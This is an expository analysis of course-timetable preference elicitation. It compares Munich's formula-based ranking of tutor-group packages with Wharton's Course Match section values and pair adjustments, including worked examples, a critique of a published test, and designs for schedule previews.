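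The 2018 working paper mentions the 30 points for a free day before the multiplication by the day's weight, so a reader can't tell whether the program multiplies those points too. The dissertation and the conference paper by Bichler and colleagues reverse the order, which makes the 30 points a fixed score. Multiplying them would also reverse the effect of the weights. Suppose a student who wants classes on Wednesday gives it a weight of 5 and every other day a weight of 1. If the program multiplied the 30 points, three groups on Wednesday would score 147, but the same three groups on Tuesday would score 245, because she would get 150 points for having Wednesday off.

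Lectures affect the scores because a day with a lecture can't be free. Suppose the student has a two-hour lecture on Monday and all her days have a weight of 5. If she adds a two-hour tutor group directly after the lecture, Monday's score rises from 5 to 10 and Tuesday still earns 30 for being free. If the group meets on Tuesday instead, Monday and Tuesday score 5 each. The first package is 30 points ahead, so tutor groups end up next to lectures wherever possible. This suits a commuter, who has to travel in on Monday anyway.

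A student with lectures on all five days gets no free-day points from any package. Her ranking then depends on her day weights, her lunch breaks and the length of each day. She can make a free day possible again by unticking a lecture she doesn't plan to attend.

### What the designers assumed

According to Merting, students in Munich spend a lot of time commuting and like to keep long stretches of the week free, for example for a part-time job. They consider long waits between classes wasted time, because it is hard to get work done in an hour or two without a suitable place to sit. The designers therefore rewarded free days, gave the most lunch points to a break of about an hour, and lowered the score of days longer than eight hours.

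Bichler and colleagues report that student representatives from the computer science department helped develop these criteria and the way the program applies them. This gave the designers some evidence about what students commonly want. But representatives can't say how much each of 1,700 people values a free day compared with a proper lunch, and Merting doesn't derive the numbers in the formula from data on students' choices.

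Students can't change these numbers. Two students who enter the same classes, hours, breaks and weights get the same list, even if one lives across the road from the university and the other an hour away. The program also multiplies the whole daily score by the day's weight, so an hour's lunch is worth ten points on a day of weight 5 and only two on a day of weight 1. But a student who would rather not come in on Friday may need lunch just as much if she does come in that day.

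The formula also does less to prevent long waits than the designers intended. Merting writes that a package's score falls as the breaks between classes grow, but the score often falls very little until the day passes eight hours. The table below shows the scores for two 90-minute classes on a day of weight 5, excluding lunch points.

| Wait between the classes | Hours on campus | Score |
|---|---|---|
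| 30 minutes | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 4 hours 30 minutes | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 hours 30 minutes | 9.5 | 3.2 |

Four extra hours of waiting lowered the score by only about half a point because a longer wait has two effects that nearly cancel out. It reduces the share of the day that the student spends in class, but it also increases f(sp), which, up to eight hours, gives one point for every two hours on campus, rounded up. On a day of exactly two, four, six or eight hours, f(sp) equals sp/2, so w/sp · f(sp) is w/2 regardless of how long she waits.

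Because of the rounding, a longer break can even raise the score. Two back-to-back classes of two hours each score 10 on a day of weight 5. With 15 minutes between them, the day lasts just over four hours, so f(sp) rises from 2 to 3 and the score becomes 14.1.

This can affect the order of the packages. Suppose a student gives Wednesday a weight of 5 and Thursday 4. Two 90-minute classes on Thursday afternoon with half an hour between them score 6.9. A class at 8:15 on Wednesday and another at 14:15 score at least 8. If the two packages are otherwise equal, the program ranks the one with the four-and-a-half-hour wait first. The student can set a minimum length for her breaks but no maximum. To avoid the long wait, she has to leave Wednesday morning or afternoon blank, which also removes packages in which those hours would have suited her.

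Under the published formula, packages should often have the same score, although Merting writes that ties almost never occur. The score doesn't change when two classes with groups of equal length on the same day swap times. If three classes all have such groups at the same three times, the six possible packages therefore tie. The formula doesn't use the time of day either, so two-hour groups at 8, 10 and 13 o'clock get the same score as two-hour groups at 10, 13 and 15 o'clock. BPS needs a ranking without ties, so the program has to order these packages some other way, but Merting gives no rule for doing so.

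The assumptions are specific to timetables but not to students. TUM also uses the tool to assign tutors to the groups they will teach. It asks each tutor how many groups she has to teach in a course, when she is free and how long her breaks must be. Day weights don't appear in its instructions for tutors. Unlike a student's package, a tutor's can contain several groups from the same course.

### Students whom the formula misjudges

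Merting accepts that a single scoring rule won't cover every case, even if most students have similar preferences. Students can review the highest-scoring packages and reorder them before submitting the list. The rule still determines which packages they see first, and it ranks every package below the ones they check.

A student who lives next to the campus may prefer one class a day because she finds it hard to concentrate for six hours. Her favourite timetables score about 75, at the bottom of the list, and no choice of day weights can put them above a timetable with everything on one day. If the maximum number of courses per day is available as a setting, she can set it to one, but that removes every timetable with more than one class on any day. If the remaining timetables fill up, she has no others on her list, although she might have accepted two classes on one day.

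Another student would rather come in on two other days than on Friday alone. If she has three tutor groups and no lectures, giving Friday a weight of 1 doesn't express this, because a timetable with everything on Friday still ranks above every two-day timetable. She has to leave Friday blank, and the system then treats it as a day she can't come in, although she only dislikes it.

Students with jobs may care more about half-days than whole days. The designers mention half-days among the blocks of time that students want to keep free, but the formula gives points only for whole free days. Two classes between 8 and 12 leave the afternoon free for a shift and the same classes between 11 and 15 don't, but apart from the lunch points both timetables get the same score. A student who always works in the afternoon can leave those hours blank, but no setting lets a student ask for any two free afternoons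 a week.

The lunch points can also work against a student who wants to finish early. On a day with weight 5, three two-hour groups in a row score 135, compared with 147 if there is an hour's lunch between two of them. She can allow timetables without a lunch break by setting her minimum lunch break to zero, but she can't tell the program to rank them first.

The formula leaves out some preferences that have nothing to do with time, such as who teaches a group. TUM says course organisers can label groups by language (German or English) and place (Garching, Hochbrück or the city centre), but the published score has no term for either. If one class is in Garching and the next is in the city centre, the formula treats the journey between them as an ordinary break. TUM recommends that students who want a group in the city centre look up when it meets, mark that time in the grid and move the packages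 containing that group to the top of the list themselves.

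## Could students give a value to each course instead?

Wharton asks students to value individual course sections, and a program adds up the values. A section is one class with its own teacher and time, so two sections of the same course are separate items. This way, the school doesn't need to know in advance what students want from a timetable. But students have to supply more numbers, and a sum leaves out some of the ways classes affect each other.

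### How Course Match ranks schedules

A student can give each section a whole number from 0 to 100. Every section starts at 0, and Course Match never assigns her a section she leaves at 0. Wharton's *Course Match User Manual v2.1* advises her to give 100 to her favourite section and to value the others relative to it. It also recommends valuing at least twice as many sections as she intends to take.

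Most Wharton courses count for either one credit unit or half a unit towards the degree. The program multiplies each course's value by its credits, so a half-unit course valued at 100 adds only 50 points to a schedule. Without this step, two half-unit courses could add 200 points, while one full-unit course carrying the same total credit could add only 100. Budish and colleagues found that students preferred the weighted version.

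A student can also adjust the score of any pair of sections by −200 to 200 points, and she sets a maximum number of credits for the semester. The program then scores a schedule as follows:

score = sum of (credits × value) for each section + sum of the adjustments for each pair in the schedule

Suppose a student wants at most two credit units. She gives 100 points to negotiations, 70 to entrepreneurship and 60 to venture capital, which are all full-unit courses, and 90 to a half-unit course on pricing. She thinks entrepreneurship and venture capital go well together, so she gives that pair 50 extra points. Four of her possible schedules would score as follows.

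| Schedule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurship and venture capital | 70 + 60 + 50 | 180 |
| Negotiations and entrepreneurship | 100 + 70 | 170 |
| Negotiations and venture capital | 100 + 60 | 160 |
| Negotiations and pricing | 100 + 0.5 · 90 | 145 |

Without the adjustment, the first schedule would score 130 and come last of the four. A student who wanted only one of those two courses could give the pair −130 points, bringing its score down to 0. She could also tick a box labelled "Never give me this combination".

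Wharton's sources are inconsistent about whether credits also affect pair adjustments. In one of the manual's examples, two courses valued at 100 and 60 with an adjustment of 40 are worth 200 together, so the adjustment is added once, whatever the credits. In another, full-unit courses A and B have values of 100 and 80, half-unit course C has a value of 60, and the pair of B and C has a value of 200. Wharton calculates the score as 100 + 1.5 · 200 = 400, so the 200 replaces the separate values of B and C, and the program multiplies it by the pair's credits. If the 200 were an adjustment, the score would be 100 + 80 + 30 + 200 = 410, and the adjustment would exceed the manual's limit of 150 points for a pair with 1.5 credits. The examples below add the adjustment once because that fits the manual's explanation of adjustments.

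Only the relative size of the numbers matters, so if a student doubled all her values and adjustments, her schedules would stay in the same order. Budish and colleagues capped adjustments at 200 because some students in early tests thought large adjustments would get them around the limit of 100 on each section.

However, putting the courses in the right order isn't enough. Suppose two students both like A best, then B, C and D. One values them at 100, 80, 70 and 40, so she prefers B and C together (150) to A and D (140). The other values D at 60 and the rest the same, so he prefers A and D (160). Students therefore have to report how much more they like one course than another. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) reports that its subjects found this harder than reporting an order.

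### Why the designers stopped at pairs

A-CEEI needs only a student's best affordable schedule at each set of prices, not her whole ranking written out. Budish and colleagues chose a language for reporting preferences that lets this schedule be found with a mixed-integer program, a standard type of problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers and all the formulas are linear.

Let xᵢ be 1 if the schedule includes section i and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 if it includes both i and j. If section i has cᵢ credits and a value of vᵢ, and the pair has an adjustment of aᵢⱼ, the program maximises

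Σ cᵢvᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼyᵢⱼ

The student's budget, her credit limit and the ban on clashes become linear inequalities. The usual way to link the two kinds of unknowns is to require yᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢ, yᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ and yᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1. The first two inequalities prevent a pair's bonus from counting when the schedule contains only one of the sections. The third ensures that a pair's penalty counts when the schedule contains both. Munich's formula, which divides by the hours on campus and moves up and down in steps, would be much harder to write in this form.

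A computer could handle adjustments for sets of three sections in a similar way. Budish and colleagues discussed allowing them but decided that the added expressiveness wasn't worth the complexity. With 350 sections, there are 61,075 pairs and about seven million sets of three. A student would leave the adjustment at zero for nearly all of them, but she would still have to work out which ones mattered to her and how they combined with the adjustments she had already made.

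### What a sum of separate values can't express

A student who wants two courses on the same day, but doesn't mind which day, can't express this with separate values. Suppose maths and programming each have a group on Monday and one on Tuesday. The two same-day packages contain, between them, the same four groups as the two mixed packages. Both pairs have the same total value, so the same-day packages can't both score higher than the mixed ones.

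If she approximates her preferences with course values, she can get the wrong fallback. Suppose she gives each Monday group 60 points and each Tuesday group 40. The Monday package correctly comes first with 120 points, but the two mixed packages score 100 each and the Tuesday package only 80. If a Monday group fills up, the mechanism will therefore put a package with classes on two days ahead of the one with both classes on Tuesday.

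Pair adjustments solve this problem. If she adds 50 points to each same-day pair, the Monday package scores 170 and the Tuesday package 130, while the mixed packages stay at 100. Because each package has only two courses, every package can have its own pair adjustment, so she can produce any ranking that the scale's limits allow.

The same method works with more courses. Suppose a student with three tutor groups values every group equally and gives every same-day pair the same bonus. A one-day timetable contains three same-day pairs, a two-day timetable contains one, and a three-day timetable contains none. The program therefore ranks her timetables by the number of days she has to come in, fewest first. The ranking is the same with four groups, where a one-day timetable has six same-day pairs, a two-day timetable has two or three, a three-day timetable has one, and a four-day timetable has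 none. Pair adjustments can therefore reward free days, as Munich's formula does.

Adjustments can also represent some gaps between three classes. If three classes of equal length always meet on the same day, the time from the first start to the last is half the sum of the times between each pair of starts. For starts at 8, 10 and 12, those times are 2, 2 and 4 hours, and half their sum is 4. A student who wants a short day can subtract points from each pair in proportion to the time between its starts, and the program will rank these timetables correctly.

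### A gap that a third class fills

Pair adjustments can fail when the course that would fill a gap also has a group on another day. Suppose that on Monday, linear algebra has a group from 8 to 10, algorithms from 10 to 12, and software engineering from 12 to 14. Each course has one other group, which meets on Tuesday for linear algebra, Wednesday for algorithms, and Thursday for software engineering.

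A student lives next to the campus and doesn't mind how many days she comes in. She prefers the tutors of the Monday groups, and getting the Monday group is worth four points to her in linear algebra, two in software engineering and one in algorithms. But she hates waiting, so a two-hour gap costs her ten points. She ranks her eight packages like this:

| Rank | Linear algebra | Algorithms | Software engineering | Her score |
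|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Monday | Monday | 7 |
| 2 | Monday | Monday | Thursday | 5 |
| 3 | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | 4 |
| 4 | Tuesday | Monday | Monday | 3 |
| 5 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | 2 |
| 6 | Tuesday | Monday | Thursday | 1 |
| 7 | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | 0 |
| 8 | Monday | Wednesday | Monday | −4 |

The last package is the only one with a gap. To put it at the bottom, she could subtract points from packages that have both linear algebra and software engineering on Monday. But her favourite package would also lose those points, because it has both courses on Monday, with algorithms filling the gap. She could offset this by adding points for taking Monday algorithms with one of the other Monday groups, but that would also raise the packages ranked second or fourth.

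No set of values and pair adjustments can reproduce her ranking. Package 1 must score higher than package 2, 3 higher than 4, 5 higher than 8, and 6 higher than 7, so packages 1, 3, 5 and 6 must have a higher total than packages 2, 4, 7 and 8. But both sets contain each of the six groups twice and each pair of groups from different courses exactly once, so the two totals are equal whatever numbers she enters.

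One adjustment for all three Monday groups would be enough to express her ranking. Munich's formula can't express it either, because it doesn't depend on who teaches a group and has no penalty for a gap as such.

### How many numbers would Munich need?

For the summer term of 2017, a computer science student's complete report would contain values for 58 tutor groups and adjustments for 1,056 pairs, or 1,114 numbers in all. At five seconds each, she would need about an hour and a half, compared with eight hours to rank the packages by hand. For the following winter, she would have 125 groups and 5,568 pairs by the larger of the two counts, or 66 groups and at most 1,633 pairs by the smaller.

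A student could leave many pairs of groups at zero unless she wanted to come in on as few days as possible. If each class spread its groups evenly over the week, about 211 of the summer pairs would have both groups on the same day, and she would have to adjust each of those pairs. Bichler and colleagues call it "utopian" to expect students to set weights for up to 50 groups per course.

A program could fill in those 211 adjustments for her. She might choose how much she values having two classes on the same day, and the program would add that number to every same-day pair. Other settings could add penalties for gaps. The university would then be predicting the patterns in her preferences, as it does in Munich, but she could still change the value of any group or pair.

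Bichler and colleagues also object that small changes in the values can alter the ranking. They cite older research on decision-making, which found that people's judgements contain a good deal of random error and that the error tends to grow with the number of attributes they consider. If a student's value for each group is off by up to 5 points, the score of a package with three groups can be off by up to 15. Two such packages with no groups in common can then be ranked in the wrong order if their true scores are less than 30 points apart. With thousands of packages, many pairs will be that close.

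This makes the exact order unreliable, but the program can't swap two packages whose values differ by much more than the errors. Munich's formula can be just as sensitive. An extra quarter of an hour that takes a day past eight hours can lower a package's score by nine points, and changing one day's weight affects every package with a class on that day.

### Munich's test of the Wharton language

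Bichler and colleagues tested whether values and pair adjustments could reproduce Munich students' rankings from the winter term of 2017–18. They used a linear program, which finds the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. For each ranking, they looked for a value wᵢ between 0 and 1 for every tutor group and an adjustment wᵢⱼ of at least −2 for every pair of groups. These limits are Wharton's divided by 100, except that they set no upper limit on adjustments.

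If package b stands directly above package b′ in the ranking, the program requires

u(b) + ε_b ≥ u(b′)

Here, u is the sum of a package's values and adjustments, and ε_b is an error of zero or more that makes up for any shortfall. The program also requires wᵢ + wⱼ + wᵢⱼ to be at least zero for each pair, again with an error term for any shortfall. Wharton has no such rule, so students there can give a pair a negative total. The program minimizes the sum of all the errors. If the sum is zero, the language can reproduce the whole ranking.

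Bichler and colleagues solved this problem for a large number of students and never reached zero. They report results for four of them.

| Packages in the ranking | Total error |
|---|---|
| 4,120 | about 0.004 |
| 4,425 | about 0.004 |
| 8,503 | about 0.005 |
| 12,370 | about 0.005 |

They conclude that Wharton's language can't represent these rankings. But the linear program they printed can't have produced these errors. If every value and adjustment is zero, all packages score zero and every condition holds without error, so the smallest possible total error is zero for any ranking. Merting prints the same program and results in his dissertation, while the conference paper by Bichler and colleagues omits the test.

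The program they actually solved must have contained another condition. It may have required each package to beat the next by a minimum margin, or it may have fixed the sum of the weights so that they couldn't all be zero. Without knowing this condition, a reader can't tell whether an error of 0.004 is large or small. For example, if the margin was one millionth, setting every weight to zero would miss it by one millionth in each of the 4,119 comparisons in the shortest ranking. The total error would be about 0.004, which is what Bichler and colleagues report, even though these weights contain no information about the ranking. With a much larger margin, the same error could mean that the weights reproduced almost the whole ranking.

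With a margin, the test would also count each of the many packages that tie under Munich's published formula as an error. This would happen even if Wharton's language reproduced every Munich score exactly, because tied packages would have equal totals.

The test is also very strict, because it requires a total error of exactly zero. One pair of packages in the wrong order at rank 9,000 would be enough to fail it, although most students that winter could expect one of their top ten. Reproducing the top of the ranking matters much more for the assignment, and the test doesn't measure whether values and adjustments can do that.

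The larger problem is that the rankings came mainly from Munich's own scoring rule. At best, the test shows that the Wharton language can't reproduce the Munich formula, but not which of the two comes closer to what students want. The same kind of test could count against Munich's method. If some students ranked timetables by their tutors, the Munich formula would fail to reproduce their rankings, while Wharton's language could easily do so.

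The gap example shows that the Wharton language cannot express some reasonable preferences over timetables. It is not known how many students in Munich have such preferences. Bichler and colleagues accept that Wharton's method may be enough when students want only a few of the groups in each course.

### The case for asking about courses

A student who gives values to a few more sections than she needs gets many fallbacks. For example, if she wants five full-unit courses and gives values to ten sections that don't clash, the program can rank 252 schedules of five sections and 385 smaller ones, compared with only ten if she listed ten packages by hand.

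In an example from Wharton's manual, a student named Lisa gave values to several sections of a negotiations course. Her favourite cost 4,900 of her 5,000 tokens. Course Match gave her a cheaper section that she liked nearly as much and spent the remaining tokens on other courses. She didn't have to foresee this or list the schedule she received.

Values also work for preferences unrelated to time. At Wharton, a student can give a section a high value because of its subject or teacher. In Munich, a student who wants to join a friend's group has to find suitable packages and move them up by hand. With course values, she could enter one high number and raise every package that contains the group. Budish and colleagues point out that the university can also use the values to learn which courses, teachers and hours students like. Wharton's preview of top-ranked schedules helps students notice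 when their numbers don't have the effect they intended.

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed computer science students about the 96 course sections offered in fall 2024, without asking about packages (Bissias, Cousins and colleagues, 2025, *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*). They argue that students can rate many single courses without too much mental effort. They also consider Wharton's twelve-page manual a heavy burden for undergraduates from many different subjects, even if business students can cope with it.

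The survey went out in May 2024, after final exams but before students had their grades. Most students were still on campus and had recently chosen their fall courses. Students who completed it received a $10 gift card. The survey first asked for each student's year or degree programme, how many courses she wanted before and after the period for adding and dropping courses, which areas of computer science interested her, and when she couldn't attend classes.

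The survey software left out courses unlikely to suit a student, based on her year and interests. First-year students saw 29 sections on average and master's students 26, but final-year undergraduates still saw 82. Students rated each section from 1 (not interested) to 7 (very interested), or chose 8 if their degree required it. Every section started at 1, so they only had to change the ratings of sections they wanted.

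The department had 2,308 students, and the researchers received 1,065 responses. They excluded 256 responses that didn't give the student's year or programme and another 109 that contained no course preferences. This left 700 usable responses, or 30 per cent of the department. Just over half of the first-year students gave a usable response, compared with a fifth of the final-year undergraduates. The longer list may have put some people off, but length can't be the only reason, since master's students saw the fewest sections and only 28 per cent of them gave a usable response.

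Although they collected ratings on a scale of eight, Bissias and colleagues used a simpler model to test assignment mechanisms. In this model, a student either wants a course or doesn't, and the value of a package is the largest number of wanted courses in it that she can take together. For a package X, they write this as

v(X) = max { |S| : S is contained in X and ZS ≤ b }

Here, |S| is the number of courses in S, and the inequalities ZS ≤ b contain the student's restrictions. They can rule out clashes, courses she doesn't want, and more courses than she has time for. They can also express that she wants one of two courses but not both. If she receives three courses she wants and two of them clash, the package is worth 2.

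Even in this model, the value of a course can depend on two others. Suppose a student wants courses A, B and C, and B clashes with both A and C, which don't clash with each other. If she has only B, adding C doesn't help, since she can still take only one course. If she has A and B, adding C lets her take two courses, A and C, instead of one. Bissias and colleagues say such cases are rare at Amherst because nearly all classes use the same standard time slots.

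The model is short and easy to compute with, but it can't rank two packages that contain the same number of wanted courses. A timetable with three courses on one day has the same value as one with the same three courses spread over three days. When the researchers generate artificial students from the survey, they treat a higher rating as a higher probability that the student wants the course, but all the courses a student ends up wanting count the same. The survey shows that hundreds of students are willing to rate dozens of courses, but it contains no choices between packages, so it can't show how well such ratings predict those choices.

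A university could also combine the two approaches. BPS only requires a ranked list as input, so Munich could keep its formula and let students add points for particular groups. With three two-hour groups, all days weighted 5 and no lunch break, a one-day timetable scores 135 and a two-day timetable with two groups back to back scores 105. If a student's friend attends the group on the second day, she could give that group 40 points. The two-day timetable would then score 145 and rank above the one-day timetable, and she would enter only one extra number.

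## How can participants check and correct a generated ranking?

A student in Munich may not know how many points a lunch break should be worth, but she can see that her top-ranked timetable has a four-hour gap on Wednesday. The program therefore shows her the first part of the generated list. If something looks wrong, she can change her settings and generate a new list, or move individual packages by hand. She can keep checking and revising the list until the deadline. Researchers call this kind of tool decision support.

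### Munich's review page

In the summer of 2017, students had to drag packages into place, although the program had already sorted them. According to Merting, this was tedious. The following winter, the page opened with the 30 highest-scoring packages in order. Students could rearrange them, go back to their settings, or accept the whole list with one click. In the winter of 2018–19, they could rank the top 40. TUM's online instructions still give the number as 30.

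When a student hovers over a package, the page shows where its tutor groups fall in the week. She can drag the package up or down, or give several packages the same rank if she doesn't mind which she gets. TUM advises students to generate at least five packages per class, and the system warns them if their constraints are too strict. At five seconds each, a student can look through 30 packages in two and a half minutes.

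In a survey after the winter assignment of 2017–18, 53 per cent of respondents agreed that ranking the generated packages was easy, and 28 per cent disagreed. Two-thirds said the packages met their expectations, and a quarter said they didn't. Only 169 of 1,736 students responded, and they already knew their timetables, which may have influenced their answers. Some complained in their comments about the effort of ranking packages, although by then they could do it with one click.

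### Changing a setting or moving a package

A participant can change a setting, which may reorder the whole list, or move one package, which leaves the others in the same order. For example, a student in the summer of 2017 might give every day a weight of 5 and find six timetables in her top 30 that put all three of her groups on a Friday. She can drag those six to the bottom of the page. But if each class spread its groups evenly over the week, there would be about 46 such timetables, ignoring clashes. Up to 40 more could therefore be further down her list, and dragging the first six doesn't affect them.

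If she lowers Friday's weight to 1 instead, the program rescores every package with a Friday class. A Friday timetable with three two-hour groups and an hour's lunch drops from 147 points to 125. The change also affects packages she was happy with, such as two-day timetables that include Friday.

Moving packages works better for exceptions that no setting covers. A student who wants to join a friend's group can drag a package containing that group from twelfth place to first. Her move shows that she prefers this package to eleven others, but the published method doesn't use it to adjust the rest of her list, so other packages with the same group stay where they were.

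Correcting the settings first makes sense because a new list may not keep changes made by hand. TUM warns tutors of a bug in the editing function. To change her available times, a tutor has to delete her list and generate a new one, so she loses any sorting she has already done.

### Schedule previews in Course Match

Wharton shows each student her ten highest-scoring schedules. Her report consists only of course values and pair adjustments, so she can't reorder the list directly. If she disagrees with the order, she has to work out which number to change.

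In the earlier example, a student valued negotiations at 100, entrepreneurship at 70, venture capital at 60 and a half-unit pricing course at 90. She added 50 points for taking entrepreneurship and venture capital together. The preview now ranks that pair first, but she realises she would rather have negotiations and entrepreneurship. She could correct this by lowering the pair adjustment to 35 or the value of venture capital to 44. Raising the value of entrepreneurship wouldn't help, because both schedules contain it, and she can't raise the value of negotiations because it is already at the maximum.

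| Schedule | Original score | Pair adjustment of 35 | Venture capital at 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurship and venture capital | 180 | 165 | 164 |
| Negotiations and entrepreneurship | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Negotiations and venture capital | 160 | 160 | 144 |
| Negotiations and pricing | 145 | 145 | 145 |

Either change puts the package with negotiations and entrepreneurship first. But lowering the value of venture capital also moves the package with negotiations and pricing above the one with negotiations and venture capital, which she may not have wanted, so she should check the rest of the preview after each change.

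Wharton gave students from 1 April to 13 August to enter and revise their preferences for fall 2026. It tells them to use the "My Schedules" tool to look for choices they dislike and adjust their numbers. It also tells those who don't want two courses together to give the combination a value below zero. A student could easily think any negative adjustment is enough. If she enters an adjustment of −50 for entrepreneurship and venture capital, the pair is still worth 80 points, more than either course alone. She can catch this mistake in "My Schedules" before the deadline.

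Other schools that use Course Match ask for less precise reports. At Vassar College, students sort courses into four groups called Favorite, Great, Good and Acceptable. Moving a course to another group signals a larger change in preference than moving it within a group. Students then see eight schedules based only on their own rankings and can revise those rankings as often as they like until preregistration closes. The University of Toronto's *A Guide to Using Course Match* advises students to check that they like every class in the schedules shown and that the times suit them.

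A student may receive a schedule that is not among those she sees, because, as Columbia Business School's *Course Match Course Selection Guide* warns, demand for her favourite classes may exceed the number of seats. A Vassar student may rank up to 25 courses. If each counts for one unit and none of them clash, she has 12,650 possible schedules of four courses, and the preview shows her eight.

### Finding the best schedules without scoring them all

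In Munich, a program can score all 5,760 packages and keep the best 30. Wharton students may have hundreds of millions of possible schedules, so a preview needs a faster method.

One option is to use the mixed-integer program that finds a student's best schedule, but without prices or a budget. Once it has found the best schedule, it adds a rule that excludes that schedule and solves the problem again. With the original values in the example above, it first finds entrepreneurship and venture capital. If x is 1 for a course in the schedule and 0 for a course outside it, the new rule is

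x(entrepreneurship) + x(venture capital) ≤ 1

The next solution is negotiations and entrepreneurship. A similar rule excludes that pair, and the third solution is negotiations and venture capital.

This simple rule works here because the student's two-unit limit leaves no room for another course. It would remove too much if the program had to exclude a schedule containing only negotiations, because it would then ban negotiations altogether. A more general rule excludes one exact schedule S:

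Σ (1 − xᵢ) over courses in S + Σ xᵢ over courses not in S ≥ 1

The left-hand side counts the courses by which a new schedule differs from S, so at least one course must change. The program solves one problem per schedule, so generating ten schedules for each of 1,700 students takes 17,000 problems per round of previews, compared with an estimated 4.25 billion in a full run of the Wharton mechanism.

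Another option is branch and bound, which builds packages one item at a time and abandons a partial package if even its best possible completion would score too low. For a Munich student with three two-hour groups and no lectures, one-day timetables score at least 121 and two-day timetables at most 117. Once the program has found 30 one-day timetables, it can drop every combination of a linear algebra group and an algorithms group on different days without trying any software engineering groups. If each class spreads its groups evenly over the week, this skips 4,608 of the 5,760 packages.

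*Generating Top-k Packages via Preference Elicitation* (Xie, Lakshmanan and Wood, 2014) uses a similar bound to stop a search early. The program looks at the most promising items first and combines them into packages. It stops when no package containing an unseen item could beat those already found.

For example, a student might want three courses and value four of those on offer at 100, 95, 90 and 60, and all the others at 40 or less. If the four don't clash, they form packages worth 285, 255, 250 and 245. A package with any other course is worth at most 100 + 95 + 40 = 235, so the program has found the best four packages without looking at the remaining courses. With pair adjustments, the bound would also have to include any bonuses the remaining courses could add.

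### When the student's numbers are uncertain

A student who gives Wednesday a weight of 4 might just as well have chosen 3 or 5. Xie and colleagues' method allows for this kind of uncertainty. They describe each package by features, such as its total cost or the average rating of its items, and calculate its score as

U(p) = w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ

Here, p₁ to pₘ are the package's features and w₁ to wₘ are the weights the user gives them. The weights are unknown, so the system assigns a probability to each possible set of weights.

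In their example, three items can form six packages of one or two items, and there are three possible sets of weights. The last two columns below follow from the scores and probabilities.

| Package | Score with weights A (30%) | Score with weights B (40%) | Score with weights C (30%) | Average score | Chance of being in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.415 | 60% |
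| Items 2 and 3 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.160 | 0.392 | 70% |
| Items 1 and 3 | 0.475 | 0.455 | 0.155 | 0.371 | 30% |
| Item 2 | 0.300 | 0.540 | 0.140 | 0.348 | 40% |
| Item 3 | 0.200 | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.304 | 0% |
| Item 1 | 0.350 | 0.310 | 0.110 | 0.262 | 0% |

If the system can show only two packages, the choice depends on what "best" means. The package of items 1 and 2 has the highest average score, followed by the package of items 2 and 3. Ranking by the chance of being in the top two reverses their order. The most likely top-two list, with a probability of 40 per cent, is the package of items 2 and 3 followed by item 2 alone, which leaves out the package of items 1 and 2.

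Munich could apply the same idea to its day weights. A package's score is a fixed number of points for free days plus the sum of each day's weight times a number that doesn't depend on the weights. The program could therefore try many sets of weights close to the ones a student entered and show her the packages that usually stay near the top. It could also point out packages whose rank changes a lot, since those are most worth checking.

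Xie and colleagues' system also learns from users' clicks. In their test, it showed five recommended packages and five random ones. The system treats a click as a preference for that package over each of the other nine, and it discards all weights that contradict those preferences. The random packages give it a chance to recover from a wrong first estimate of the user's preferences.

In a test on packages of basketball players, with 100 simulated users whose weights were randomly generated, the top of the list stopped changing after only a few clicks. That doesn't show the list was right. The simulated users also always clicked the package with the highest true score, and their preferences followed the formula exactly. Real students make mistakes and may care about things that aren't among the features.

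### What the top of the list leaves out

A student who lives next to the campus and prefers one class a day would probably see no suitable timetable on Munich's review page. If groups are spread evenly over the week, about 230 of the 5,760 combinations put all three classes on one day. With three two-hour groups and no lectures, all of these score higher than any other timetable. Unless clashes rule out nearly nine-tenths of them, they fill all 30 places on the page, so the timetables she wants don't appear and she can't drag them up.

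Five random packages would help her notice the problem. Under the same assumption, 48 per cent of all combinations have classes on three different days, so there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the five would be a three-day timetable. She could drag that one to the top, but more than 2,700 others would still be at the bottom. To move them all, she would need a setting that rewards classes on separate days.

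Random packages would be less useful to a student looking for a particular algorithms group. Only one package in 24 contains it, so the chance of seeing it among five random packages is about 19 per cent. A search box that lists all packages with a chosen group would serve her better.

The 30 packages may also be less varied than they seem. Packages that differ only in the order of the classes can tie in groups of six, so a page of 30 might show only five different weekly timetables. The program could combine each group into one entry to make room for more timetables, but students who care about particular tutors would need a way to see the separate packages.

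Merting argues that students who check the first 10 to 30 packages cover the most important part of their list, because few receive anything ranked lower. But if the formula wrongly ranks a student's favourite package at number 2,000, she won't find it by checking only the first 30.

Mistakes further down the ranking matter when popular items run out. Wharton's manual describes a student who values one section of negotiations at 100 and all her other courses at 1 or 2. Assume she has valued nine other courses, wants at most five in total, and none of them clash or count for less than a full unit. Every schedule with negotiations scores at least 100, while a schedule without it scores at most 10. There are 256 schedules with negotiations, so the first one without it ranks 257th.

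If the negotiations section costs more than her whole budget, she can't get any of the top 256 schedules in her ranking. Her schedule then depends on which of the other courses she valued at 1 and which at 2, a difference she may hardly have thought about. She can't see this in the preview of ten schedules, because all ten include negotiations.

A better preview would let her remove a section and see how the result changes. The program would only have to set x for negotiations to 0 and solve again. In Munich, a student could hide all packages with the popular Monday group and check which ones replace them. This would direct her attention to the fallbacks she is most likely to need.

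### Accepting the list unread

On Munich's review page, a student can accept the list without reading any of its 30 packages. Merting doesn't report how many students reordered packages, went back to their settings or accepted the first list they saw, so the published results don't show how much students checked their rankings.

Accepting an unread list can still be better than writing a short one, because the generated list contains hundreds of fallbacks, far more than bidders in the laboratory auctions chose. A student whose preferences match the formula loses little by accepting the list at once. Students with unusual preferences are at risk because they may not realise that the formula has ranked packages wrongly for them. Requiring everyone to drag packages into place, as in the summer of 2017, makes students look at the packages, but it also takes time for those whose lists were already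 right.

If a Munich student ignores a generated package, it stays on her list, and she may receive a timetable she doesn't want. A Wharton student can't receive a section she has ignored, so she may have too few fallbacks if she overlooks some.

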